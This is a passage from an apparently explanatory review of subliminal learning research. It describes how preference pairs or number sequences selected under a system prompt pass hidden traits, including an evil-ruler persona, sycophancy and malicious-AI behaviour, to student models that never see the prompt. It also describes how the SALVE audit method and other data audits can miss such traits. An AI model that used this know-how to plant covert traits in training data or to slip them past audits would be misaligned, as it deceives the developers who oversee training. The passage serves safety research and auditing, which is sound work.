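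When OLMo2-7B-Instruct was both teacher and student, it almost never mentioned the animal before training. After training, in many cases, it mentioned the animal without a system prompt nearly as frequently as the original model did with the prompt. The effect was weaker when the teacher and student came from different model families. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 student mentioned the animal in 29.9% of answers when the same model had selected the pairs and in 3.2% when Qwen3-8B had selected them.

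The language experiments used a system prompt instructing the teacher to answer everything in a target language, such as Spanish. The group used an automatic language detector to remove any pair in which the target language made up an estimated 5% or more of the prompt or either answer. With OLMo2-7B-Instruct as the teacher, students still learned to answer the ten English questions in the target language. The effect was clearest when the student was OLMo2-7B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. Before training, the students essentially always answered in English.

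These students could already answer in all ten languages when a system prompt asked them to, so training only had to change when they used Spanish, not teach it to them from English text. In the paper's description, the filter removed only the target language, so some Portuguese or French could have remained in the Spanish dataset. But in their notes (2026) on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, a member of the group, Era Syla and Jiaqian Li describe the selected examples as English-only.

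When the teacher and student came from different model families, the share of text in the target language rose and fell during training, and students often ended up repeating themselves. The group excluded gibberish from the measurements because the language detector assigns even repeated punctuation to some language.

The group also tried a system prompt that described an evil ruler determined to subordinate humanity. OLMo2-1B-Instruct scored 660,355 pairs, with every answer cut to 20 tokens. The group kept the top tenth of the positive scores, or 28,361 pairs, which implies that about 43% of all pairs had a positive score. The prompt weakened about as many labels as it strengthened, as we would expect if most pairs had nothing to do with the persona. Dividing by length made no difference here because all the answers had the same length.

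Three larger students, from the OLMo 3, Gemma and rnj-1 families, trained on these pairs for eight passes. When asked how they would handle challenges to their authority as ruler of a kingdom, they gave evil answers about as often as the same models did with the evil-ruler prompt, or more often. The result was weaker for a question about whether to build a hospital or a weapons factory, where only the OLMo 3 student chose evil answers clearly more often than both the untrained model and a student trained on a random subset of the same size.

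These comparisons somewhat favour the method. They use each student's highest rate among 11 checkpoints, and some of the prompted models scored lower only because they refused to answer. Every question also included the statement that the model ruled a kingdom, which encourages the persona.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested a trait more relevant to ordinary assistants. They used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs under a system prompt demanding extreme sycophancy, and another 25,000 under one describing a malicious AI. They then trained OLMo-2-1B-Instruct and four unrelated models on each set. In all five, DPO raised the targeted trait above its level in both the untrained model and a model trained on random pairs. They measured sycophancy by how much a model's answers to factual questions changed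 when the user stated a belief. They could also often recover a description of the selecting prompt from the data.

The random subsets show that the effect doesn't come from DPO on this kind of data in general. Neither group reports training on the selected pairs with swapped labels. Swapping would reverse the sign of every score, so it should reduce sycophancy in a student that already shows it. It would barely reduce how often students mention the animals, because the untrained students almost never did.

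Number sequences transfer traits between model families much less readily. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of its answers, compared with only a few per cent for the Llama student. Aden-Ali and colleagues suspect that different models represent ordinary text similarly but random numbers differently.

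### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain their results with a simplified picture of a language model, which they call log-linearity:

log p(answer, given s) ≈ u(s) · v(answer)

Here u(s) is a vector for the system prompt, v(answer) is a vector of the same length for the answer together with the question it responds to, and the dot is the inner product. Write d for u(s) − u(none), the direction in which the system prompt moves the model. Before the division by length, a pair's score is then approximately

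score ≈ d · [v(chosen) − v(rejected)]

A pair scores highly when the difference between its two answers points in the same direction as the system prompt. If the answers are about tax forms and the prompt is about owls, the match will be tiny but rarely exactly zero.

A rough calculation shows how much selection can do with such small correlations. In conference slides, Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of vectors with about 10,000 entries. Suppose each pair's difference has length 1 and points in a random direction. Its correlation with d will typically be about 0.01, positive or negative. If we add up the differences from 70,000 random pairs, the sum's correlation with d is still only about 0.01.

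A set of 70,000 pairs from the top 5% of the positive scores has an average correlation with d of about 0.023, so the pairs add up to about 1,640 along d. In all the other directions they largely cancel out, leaving a total of about 265. The sum therefore has a correlation of 0.99 with d, although hardly any single pair has one above 0.04. A person or model reading the pairs one at a time would have almost nothing to notice. Real answers don't point in random directions, so the effect should be less clean in practice.

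The same method could select single answers for supervised fine-tuning, but the group expects it to work less well. The answers in such a dataset tend to share many features, and training on them shifts the student towards those features. Subtracting the rejected answer from the chosen one removes much of what the two share and leaves a wider range of directions to select from.

The evidence for log-linearity comes mainly from *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). Golowich, Liu and Shetty arranged a model's log-probabilities in large tables, with a row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations. If the inner-product formula held exactly for vectors with 100 entries, every row would be a weighted sum of the same 100 basic rows.

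Real tables come close to this pattern. The approximation error falls steadily as the number of basic rows grows, in much the same way for small and large tables. The pattern is absent when training starts and emerges early in pretraining. Golowich and colleagues could generate a coherent continuation of a prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

Aden-Ali and colleagues found a similar decline in error for chat models, using 2,000 system prompts and 2,000 answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee an accurate value for every entry in the table. This is a limitation here because a pair's score is a small difference between large log-probabilities, so an approximation that is good on average could still get the score wrong.

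### What the theorem promises

To predict the effect of training, the group assumes that DPO mainly changes u(none), the vector for a model without a system prompt, and leaves the answer vectors v almost unchanged. Each selected pair moves u(none) along the difference between its two answer vectors, and these moves add up to a shift roughly along d. The student then behaves somewhat as if it had the system prompt.

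They support this with a theorem. If the teacher is the student's starting model and the student comes close to the lowest possible DPO loss on the selected pairs, then the student's values of ρ on those pairs will correlate with the pairs' scores.

The theorem assumes that the inner-product formula holds for every model that training could reach, always with the same answer vectors. The error in the formula must be less than a twentieth of the smallest selected score. The largest score can be at most C times the smallest, and a few unusual pairs must not dominate any direction. The guaranteed correlation is at least

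1 / (10 · C^1.5)

This is 0.1 at best, and 0.035 if the largest score is twice the smallest.

Even this small correlation is less informative than it seems, because it is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, computed without subtracting their averages. Selection makes every score positive, and a student that has learned the labels has a positive ρ on most pairs, so some correlation follows almost automatically.

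The theorem also applies only to the pairs in the dataset, not to what the student writes when it answers freely. If the pairs cover enough directions, the change in any other answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of the changes on the pairs, but some weights can be negative. Suppose there are two pairs, both with a score of 1, and the trained student has a ρ of 1 on one and 0.2 on the other. The correlation is 0.83, but for a free answer with weights of −1 and 2, the system prompt raises the log-probability by 1 while training lowers it by 0.6.

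Real training also stops far short of what the theorem requires. Even if all the scores are equal, the average loss must be within 0.001 of its minimum, which is practically zero here. With β = 0.04, ρ would have to reach about 170 on a typical pair, which is very unlikely in a single pass over the data.

The group's measurements are better evidence than the theorem. They took 500 random pairs from the full dataset, where scores can be negative as well as positive. For each pair, they compared the trained student's ρ with the change in margin that the system prompt causes in the untrained student. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model was both teacher and student, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.57 across ten animals. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The students in these runs mentioned the animal in 29.9% and 3.2% of their answers, respectively, so the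 correlation was at least higher where the students mentioned the animal more often.

The theorem doesn't cover transfer between model families, which would require different models to have similar answer vectors. The group compared the 100 most important directions in pairs of models. A few matched almost perfectly, and the overall overlap was well above chance but far from complete. This partial overlap fits the finding that transfer between families is possible but usually weaker than within a family.

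### A larger β can strengthen the transfer

Feng and colleagues used logit-linear selection to test how the training settings affect the result. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct was both teacher and student, and the system prompt told the model to love owls. They measured the percentage of a student's short stories that contained owls, which was 0.5% before training. For each setting, they tried several learning rates and reported the one with the most transfer, excluding any at which fewer than 90% of the stories were coherent.

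Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the transfer for every adapter size and for full fine-tuning, although a larger β might be expected to protect the student by holding it closer to the reference model. This held for pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and from SHP, a dataset built from Reddit. At β = 0.02 or below, students either barely acquired the preference or stopped writing coherently. At β = 0.64, they lost some or all of what they had gained at 0.16.

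In the exact solution behind DPO, a smaller β means a larger change. But real runs stop long before reaching it, and β also determines how soon a pair stops influencing training. At ρ = 20, a pair has a weight of 0.31 when β is 0.04 and 0.04 when β is 0.16. With a small β, pairs that the student has already learned keep changing it, perhaps making its text incoherent before the trait becomes strong. The experimenters would then have to use a lower learning rate and accept less transfer. This explanation is plausible but untested.

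The students also seem to have learned the pairs better at β = 0.16. Feng and colleagues measured how often a student ranked the answers in a new pair correctly before training on it. Both this accuracy and the transfer rose between β = 0.04 and 0.16. At 0.64, accuracy rose further, but the students wrote about owls less often. So a student can get better at reproducing the labels while showing less of the trait that guided the selection. Similarly, DPO taught students to rank Markdown higher without using noticeably more of it.

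### Adapter rank and the amount of data

Wherever the owl preference transferred, it transferred more strongly with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning. The effect of an adapter's rank, the number of directions in which it can change each weight matrix, was less consistent. Transfer fell as rank increased on some datasets and stayed roughly flat on others.

Preliminary runs that the same group described in a forum post in July 2026 had shown the opposite trend. They used the same model and trait and the top 5% of pairs, and the students mentioned owls in more of their stories as the rank increased. The two sets of runs differ in several ways:

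| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates considered | Only those with fully coherent stories | Those with at least 90% coherent stories |
| Story prompts | One | Ten |
| What counted as an owl | The animal's name | Also owl species, hooting and owl-like characters |
| Data | One large preference dataset | Four existing datasets and one synthetic one |

The coherence rule may be the most important difference. Small adapters tend to need high learning rates, which are also most likely to damage a student's writing. A stricter rule could therefore have excluded the settings where small adapters transferred most. The July trend was also absent when students had to name their favourite animal in one word, so it may have depended on the measure.

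In the November results on the Stack Exchange pairs, the best learning rates for ranks 1 and 32 were at the edge of the range the group tried, so these adapters might have done even better with learning rates outside it. It isn't yet clear how rank affects transfer among adapters trained on selected pairs.

The trend is clearer in supervised fine-tuning on number sequences. With 25,800 sequences, transfer fell steadily as rank increased from 1 to 256. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks, but it used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the smallest adapters showed the most transfer.

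More data reduced the differences between ranks. With 10,000 sequences, only the lowest ranks acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, every rank tested acquired it strongly, and so did full fine-tuning. The extra data had to be new sequences rather than more passes over the same ones. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher ranks had a weaker preference than after two passes over 25,800. A preference that does not transfer under full fine-tuning on a small dataset may therefore still transfer on a large one.

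The amount of data matters for DPO as well. Another experiment in the July post used number sequences from the animal-loving teacher as the chosen answers and sequences from the untrained model as the rejected ones. About 26,000 pairs had almost no effect at any rank, while about 250,000 transferred the trait at every rank. Magistrali and colleagues had obtained large shifts for cats and lions with at most 30,000 pairs, perhaps because they had a judge pick the most and least suitable of five sequences instead of using unselected ones.

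Feng and colleagues compared selected pairs with random ones. They had the model answer questions with and without the owl prompt, used the prompted answer as the chosen one, and removed every pair with a detectable reference to owls. Training on 4,000 random pairs barely transferred the owl preference, while training on the 4,000 highest-scoring pairs clearly transferred it at every rank except the highest.

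### The simplicity hypothesis

Small adapters, larger values of β and more unique data all make it harder for a student to fit each example separately. This may be why they make the student more likely to adopt the teacher's trait, which Feng and colleagues consider the simpler solution. Memorisation requires storing something new for each example, whereas a liking for owls slightly improves the fit to all of them.

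This also fits the log-linear account, in which one change to u(none) affects every answer. If training can change the student only in limited ways, it may have to make such a general change. Full fine-tuning can also change the vectors of individual answers, which the theorem assumes stay fixed.

The clearest evidence comes from student models trained on number sequences. A student with a rank-128 adapter, trained on 10,000 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, never named cats as its favourite animal. When training included a penalty on large weights, a student with the same kind of adapter named cats 78% of the time. The penalty also concentrated the weight changes in fewer directions. With only the strongest direction kept in each weight matrix, the student still named cats 72% of the time.

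If the hypothesis is right, more complex traits should need more directions. Feng and colleagues tested this with a teacher that answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The habit transferred best when the student's adapter had rank 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. By one measure, the teacher's habit needed about three directions. But they used only one such teacher, whose own adapter had rank 8, so the best rank for the student might depend on the teacher's adapter rather than the trait.

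They could only partly separate these possibilities in a toy experiment in which a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying a teacher's outputs on random noise. When they restricted the teacher's update to a given rank, the student's accuracy stopped improving once the student's rank was near that value. With an unrestricted teacher, accuracy rose until the student's rank reached about 16, which is also roughly the rank needed to learn the digits from labelled images.

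Other results limit the hypothesis. After training on a million sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls, a fully fine-tuned student named owls 86% of the time, although its changes were spread over a very large number of directions, so transfer doesn't require a compact change. When the group gave the teacher its preference by altering its activations instead of its system prompt, transfer was about the same at every rank from 1 to 256.

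Restricting a student can also prevent transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues almost eliminated it by applying a KL penalty early in supervised fine-tuning, and the decline at β = 0.64 shows that a strong penalty can have a similar effect in DPO. Feng and colleagues expect an optimum that depends on the trait's complexity, but they can't yet predict where it lies because they have no independent way to measure complexity in a language model.

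They also didn't analyse the directions of change in the students trained on selected preference pairs. Doing so at each value of β would show whether the students that wrote most about owls also changed in the fewest directions.

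## Recovering the trait from the data when the student does not show it

Several students in the earlier experiments did not take on the trait of the model that had shaped their training data. Their behaviour alone can't show whether the data contained too little of the trait or the students failed to learn it. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), a method that examines the data separately by searching for the system prompt that best explains it. If that prompt describes a love of cats, the data probably contained evidence of the trait, even if a student trained on it does not show it.

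Reading the data is a poor way to recover the trait. Anthropic's blog post on the original number-sequence experiments reports that neither manual inspection nor language models prompted to classify the data could reliably find it. Readable text is not much easier for people to judge. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 fine-tuning datasets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

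### Why the data should identify the prompt

Suppose a model with the system prompt s* writes a dataset. Keep the model's weights fixed and measure how well it predicts the same dataset under another prompt, s. With unlimited data, the average loss is

loss(s) = H(s*) + KL(s*, s)

Here H(s*) is the entropy of the answers under the original prompt s*, which measures how unpredictable they are. KL(s*, s) is the KL divergence between the model's answers under s* and its answers under s. Only the KL term depends on s, and it is zero when s is the original prompt, so no other prompt can predict the data better.

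For example, suppose a cat prompt raises the share of sequences that begin with 9 from 20% to 30%. If we look only at whether each sequence begins with 9, the cat prompt has a loss of 0.611 on the data it produced, compared with 0.639 for no prompt. A prompt that raised the share to 40% would overshoot and have a loss of 0.632. This works even if the number 9 has no connection with cats.

Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions about the model, no other prompt fits the data as well as the original. In practice, a paraphrase may fit almost as well. Real data also depart from the theory because the datasets are finite, the group filtered them for correct formatting, and the model's default settings excluded its least likely tokens. The result also doesn't provide a way to find the best prompt among all possible texts.

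### How SALVE searches for the prompt

SALVE starts with a soft prompt, a set of 128 adjustable vectors that replace the words of a system prompt. Gradient descent changes these vectors to lower the loss on the data, while the model stays fixed. The vectors don't have to match any real words, so the search is much easier than one over text, but a person can't read the result.

The next step is to ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. It often replies with a readable description of what the vectors represent, but sometimes gives a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".

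SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time with a beam search. It samples 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, tests all 64 candidates as system prompts on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss. After up to 12 rounds, it returns the best prompt it has tested. A run takes about an hour and a half on one high-end GPU.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 10,000 number sequences under each of four prompts, which told it to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each dataset, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. With these prompts, the model named the animal as its favourite in 88% of answers on average, compared with 4% without a system prompt.

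The loss per token was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.437 with the prompts SALVE recovered and 0.410 with the original prompts, so SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap. The whole gap is small, since the original prompts made each token only about 12% more likely on average, but it adds up over thousands of sequences.

Most other search methods failed. GPT-5.4-mini, which proposed prompts after seeing examples and the losses of earlier attempts, never named the animal. But it succeeded in all five runs on data from a model told to use only the digits 6 and 7. The method could evidently recover an instruction visible in the numbers, but not a hidden preference. Some other methods lowered the loss considerably with gibberish, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a readable explanation.

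### Recovery from data that barely changed the student

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as well as Qwen. They used supervised fine-tuning to train each student on sequences from a prompted copy of the same model. For each dataset, they tried five learning rates and used the one that changed the student's preference most. The two Llama students still changed very little, but SALVE recovered the animal reliably whether or not the student's behaviour had changed.

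This suggested that the Llama students were failing to learn something present in their data. The group reasoned that the usual training method, which adds small adapters to the network's internal layers, might be badly suited to imitating a system prompt, so they tried two changes to make training more like learning a new prompt.

Two changes strengthened the transfer and produced it in the Llama students. The first was to add 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, either random vocabulary items or non-animal emojis. These gave the network more positions in which to store something that acts like an instruction. The second was to train only the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector. Training only the unembedding matrix, which turns the network's final vectors into scores for the next token, did not have a comparable effect, although it has the same number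 of parameters.

A lack of signal in the data therefore can't explain the Llama results, because the same sequences produced the trait under different training. However, the experiment with added tokens also used those tokens during testing, so it doesn't show that the preference would appear under the model's ordinary system prompt.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found a similar mismatch. They added a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations while it wrote numbers, instead of giving it a system prompt. Some vectors made the teacher favour a whole statement, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". After supervised fine-tuning on the numbers, the students still gave these statements a low probability. But when the researchers froze the original model and trained a single new vector on the same numbers, that vector closely matched the teacher's. Adding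 it to the original model could make the model repeat the false statement about Obama.

Morgulis and Hewitt conclude that transfer depends on whether fine-tuning shifts the student enough to overcome its prior. Hu and colleagues put more weight on the training method. The two explanations are compatible, since a better method can produce a larger shift. For the Llama students' animal preferences, at least, training could overcome the prior.

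### Diluted data

In another test, Hu and colleagues replaced a growing share of Qwen's biased sequences with random numbers or sequences from an unprompted copy of the model. As the biased share fell, the students' preference for the animal weakened and SALVE identified it less often. SALVE still identified the animal in at least some runs wherever the data changed the student's behaviour.

Dilution reduces the evidence in the data, so we would expect it to affect both recovery and behaviour. Switching from Qwen to Llama, however, mainly affected how much the student learned. A close match between recovery and behaviour in one model therefore doesn't mean that SALVE can predict which models will change.

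The match was less clear for eagles because Qwen students often answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, many students did the same but still mentioned their animal in everyday answers.

### Preference pairs that changed every student

For DPO, Hu and colleagues applied SALVE to preference pairs they had selected with a system prompt for sycophancy or misalignment. They had selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for each trait. Training on these pairs had moved all five student models towards the intended trait, so SALVE had to find a trait that the students did show.

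The theory gives less support here. Let w be the amount by which the selection prompt changes the teacher's margin on a pair. If the pair's label were a probability of σ(βw) that the chosen answer is better, the selection prompt would minimise the DPO loss, because it changes the margin by exactly w. But ordinary DPO treats the chosen answer as certainly better, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and a prompt that widens the margins further can fit better than the selection prompt.

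Hu and colleagues point out that the two versions roughly agree when σ(βw) is close to 1, but they calculate that it averages only about 0.73 on the selected pairs. Their proof also requires the same model to select the pairs and search for the prompt, which was true only for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

The group ran SALVE three times per trait on each student's starting model, using the DPO loss. To score a recovered prompt, they had Claude Sonnet 5 read it and predict five ways training on the data might change a model. A separate call to Claude checked whether any prediction matched the trait. The score is the share of ten such attempts that succeeded. The table lists the scores from highest to lowest and gives each loss as an average over the three runs.

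| Model | Sycophancy scores | Loss | Misalignment scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.0, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.355 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.320 |
| Rnj-1 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.678 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.658 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.627 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.616 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.639 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.561 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.575 |

The individual Llama scores average 0.30 for sycophancy and 0.43 for misalignment, although the paper's own summary gives 0.43 and 0.50.

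Five of the 15 sycophancy prompts scored 0.1 or less, so a developer who ran SALVE once could easily have missed a trait that DPO would install. But for both traits, every model had at least one prompt that scored 0.8 or higher, so SALVE could find both traits in the pairs for all five models, though not in every run.

Some failures were misleading as well as vague. One sycophancy prompt from OLMo-2-1B was a request for mean remarks, nearly the opposite of flattery. One of Qwen's described a sarcastic assistant that sends cat pictures. A prompt could also score highly with very little relevant text. Llama's highest-scoring misalignment prompt was mostly gibberish but contained the words "You evil Hack".

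A recovered prompt can also reflect the tendencies of the model that writes it. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues used supervised data that taught models to give harmful answers in a cipher. From this data, Gemma 4 31B often produced prompts about refusing harmful requests. These prompts would still alert a developer that the data concerned harmful requests, but they describe the opposite of the behaviour it taught.

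The losses don't show which prompts to trust. A prompt that changes nothing has a loss of 0.693. Rnj-1's sycophancy prompts barely improved on this but identified the trait well, while Qwen's had lower losses and mostly missed it. Within a model, though, a more thorough search helped. Sampling many complete prompts and keeping the one with the lowest loss gave average scores of 0.46 for sycophancy and 0.44 for misalignment, and beam search raised these to 0.65 and 0.75.

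As a control, the group ran SALVE on 25,000 random pairs. Almost all the recovered prompts were generic and scored near zero. An empty prompt from Llama scored 0.4 for sycophancy, because Claude included sycophancy among its five guesses in four of ten attempts despite having no text to judge. A modest score is therefore weak evidence for a trait that an auditor would suspect anyway.

### A bias inside the model that its answers don't show

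Training can also leave a trace of a trait inside the student without changing its answers. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) tested whether students would pick up a teacher's preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of eight models, but the increase in how often students chose that letter ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

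In Phi-3-medium, the researchers found a clear, controllable internal representation of the bias, but the model's letter choices did not show the bias. Testing only its answers would have missed what it had learned. However, an internal representation is not evidence that the model will act on it.

A model's representation of a subject does not necessarily reveal its attitude to that subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers from teachers that loved, hated or only thought about owls or the colour crimson. The researchers measured how the students represented unrelated images, and found that the representations moved towards the teacher's subject by a similar amount in all three cases.

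Students whose teacher loved the subject named owls as their favourite animal 9% of the time and crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time. When the teacher hated the subject, the figures were 0% and 3%. An auditor who looked only at the image representations would have detected owls in both cases, but could not have told whether the student had learned to like them.

### What an audit of the data can establish

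If SALVE repeatedly recovers the same trait from a dataset but not from a matched control, a developer can conclude that the data contain evidence of the trait that this model can use. The developer would still need to train a student with the intended settings and test its behaviour to find out whether training changes the student, and by how much.

A dataset may be unsafe even if the test student doesn't change. The Llama students barely changed under the usual training method, but acquired the preference when trained on the same sequences with a different method. A developer who approves a dataset after one such test should repeat the test before using the dataset with a different model or training method.

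A negative audit shows only that a particular method found nothing in a certain number of runs. For Llama and Qwen, two of the three sycophancy runs failed. If each run has a two-in-three chance of failing, three independent runs will all miss the trait about 30% of the time, and it would take eight runs to bring that below 5%.

More runs won't help much if the method is suited to a different kind of signal. On numbers from teachers biased with an activation vector, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, it considered a prompt that named the animal but chose another prompt, often perhaps because a more generic one fitted the numbers better. Conversely, when the teacher's bias came from a system prompt, Morgulis and Hewitt could not recover a vector in preliminary tests, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no reliable transfer with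 vectors trained on such data. A developer who doesn't know how a bias entered the data would need to try to recover both a prompt and a vector.

Madl (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. He trained students to match a teacher's outputs but excluded the teacher's favoured name from the loss. The students' probability for that name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because related words carried the preference. A scan of the trained model for unusually likely words could detect this preference. When he excluded the words that marked agreement or correction, sycophancy still transferred at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and four audits failed to detect it.

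Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on data deliberately built to carry a trait, so its error rate on ordinary preference data is unknown. Still, it would be a useful check on the judge-selected number sequences from Magistrali and colleagues. If SALVE recovered a love of pandas from the panda judge's pairs but not from pairs with random labels, that would be strong evidence that the labels carried the trait and DPO failed to pass it on. If it recovered nothing, the result would be harder to interpret unless SALVE had succeeded on the cat and lion pairs.

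## Which traits a base model will take on

Some student models barely change when they train on data that carries a trait, so the outcome must depend on the student as well as the data. Most of the direct evidence about this dependence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the dependence to how a model represents the trait internally. They argue that fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model gives the student a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

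### How to measure the vector

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. Write h for the activations at the point where the model is about to begin its answer. For a cat-loving teacher, the group computed two averages over the same number prompts:

teacher vector = average of [h(original model, cat prompt) − h(original model, neutral prompt)]

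student vector = average of [h(trained student, neutral prompt) − h(original model, neutral prompt)]

The teacher vector shows how the cat instruction shifts the model, and the student vector shows how training shifts it. The directions of the two vectors became more similar as training went on. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

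Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it suggest that these vectors cause most of the transfer. Adding the student vector to the original model produced the trait without any training, although in Qwen it did not fully reproduce the trained student's preference for cats. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the trait. Almost nothing transferred when the group removed the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, even though the teacher still had its system prompt.

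### Traits that steering cannot produce

If students learn traits through such vectors, a trait whose vector has no effect on a model should not transfer to it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each animal, they added the teacher vector to the original model and recorded the highest rate at which the model named that animal as its favourite. They then fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured the animal. In Qwen, the correlation between the steering rate and the student's final rate was 0.752. With 16 animals, a 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

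Steering never made Qwen choose raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and fine-tuning didn't teach it to prefer them either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed the same general pattern. For those two models, the group excluded steering settings so strong that the model named the animal even when asked for its least favourite.

Peacocks were an exception in Qwen. Steering worked well, but the student had not learned the preference after two passes over the data. After ten passes it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. Steering therefore seems better at identifying traits that a model won't learn than at predicting how quickly it will learn the others.

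A student that shows no trait may still have learned the vector, because the data can move the student in a direction that makes little difference to its answers. In further fine-tuning experiments, the group steered teachers with random vectors, and students trained on the teachers' numbers picked up those vectors too. Students also picked up vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had only a weak effect on the teacher's answers, but the students' behaviour did not change in the same way.

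*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in Llama. The study fine-tuned students on numbers from prompted copies of the same model, and used the probabilities the students gave to a fixed set of answers to track how they moved towards each trait. On average, the Llama students moved towards all five animals tested, but they named only owls much more often. The table shows how often the models named each animal.

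| Animal | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.11% | 0.08% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.37% | 0.78% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.47% | 0.61% |

Runs varied widely around these averages. For tigers in Qwen, the standard deviation was 25.9 points, larger than the average. Still, the starting rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn. The rate for whales began at about 0.5% in both models and reached 48% in one. In the fine-tuning experiments of van der Weijden and colleagues, a Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump as its favourite politician 0.06% of the time, compared with 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved him.

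A low starting rate is less of an obstacle in supervised fine-tuning than in the exact solution behind DPO, where a fixed reward multiplies the student's existing odds. In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates a teacher that already has the trait, so the size of the change doesn't depend on the student's starting rate. The same may not be true of reinforcement learning, where a rarely used name provides little gradient.

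### Is steering the best predictor?

The strength of the teacher's own preference is a simpler measure than the steering effect and may predict transfer just as well. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned 102 copies of Pythia-160M, a very small model, to prefer dogs, using different settings for each. They then used each copy as a teacher, training a student on numbers it generated. The steering effect had a correlation of 0.796 with transfer, compared with 0.859 for the teacher's preference. The teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variation in the students' ranking, and adding the steering effect explained only another 0.3 percentage points.

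However, Tang and colleagues varied the teacher and kept the trait and the student's starting model the same, so differences in the student's prior could not have affected their result. Blank and colleagues instead varied the trait. Measuring how strongly each of their 16 prompted teachers preferred its animal would show whether steering also helps explain their results. If the raccoon prompt hardly increased the Qwen teacher's preference for raccoons, for example, that alone would explain why the preference failed to transfer.

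A teacher's stated preference doesn't fully predict what its student will learn either. Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each next word. They trained teachers to prefer bears by fine-tuning them on documents that mentioned people's fondness for bears. When these mentions came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers preferred bears about as strongly, but the students picked up much less of the preference.

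Their experiments also separate a model's ability to pass on a trait from its ability to acquire one. They took 13 versions of Pythia-160M saved at different points in its original training, and fine-tuned each on numbers from every other. The version from step 85,000 was a better teacher than student, because its numbers gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave the step-85,000 version itself. Across 13 such sets of comparisons, a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with a correction for how close together the versions were, explained about 95 to 98% of the variation in transfer. So when a trait fails to pass between two copies of a model, the model may be a poor teacher, a poor student or both.

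### Students that ended below their starting rate

When teacher and student are different models, fine-tuning the student on numbers the teacher generated can make it show less of the teacher's trait than before. Blank and colleagues ran such experiments in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and from the 7B Qwen model to other sizes of Qwen. In each row, the teacher's trait was a preference for the animal listed.

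| Teacher | Student | Animal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
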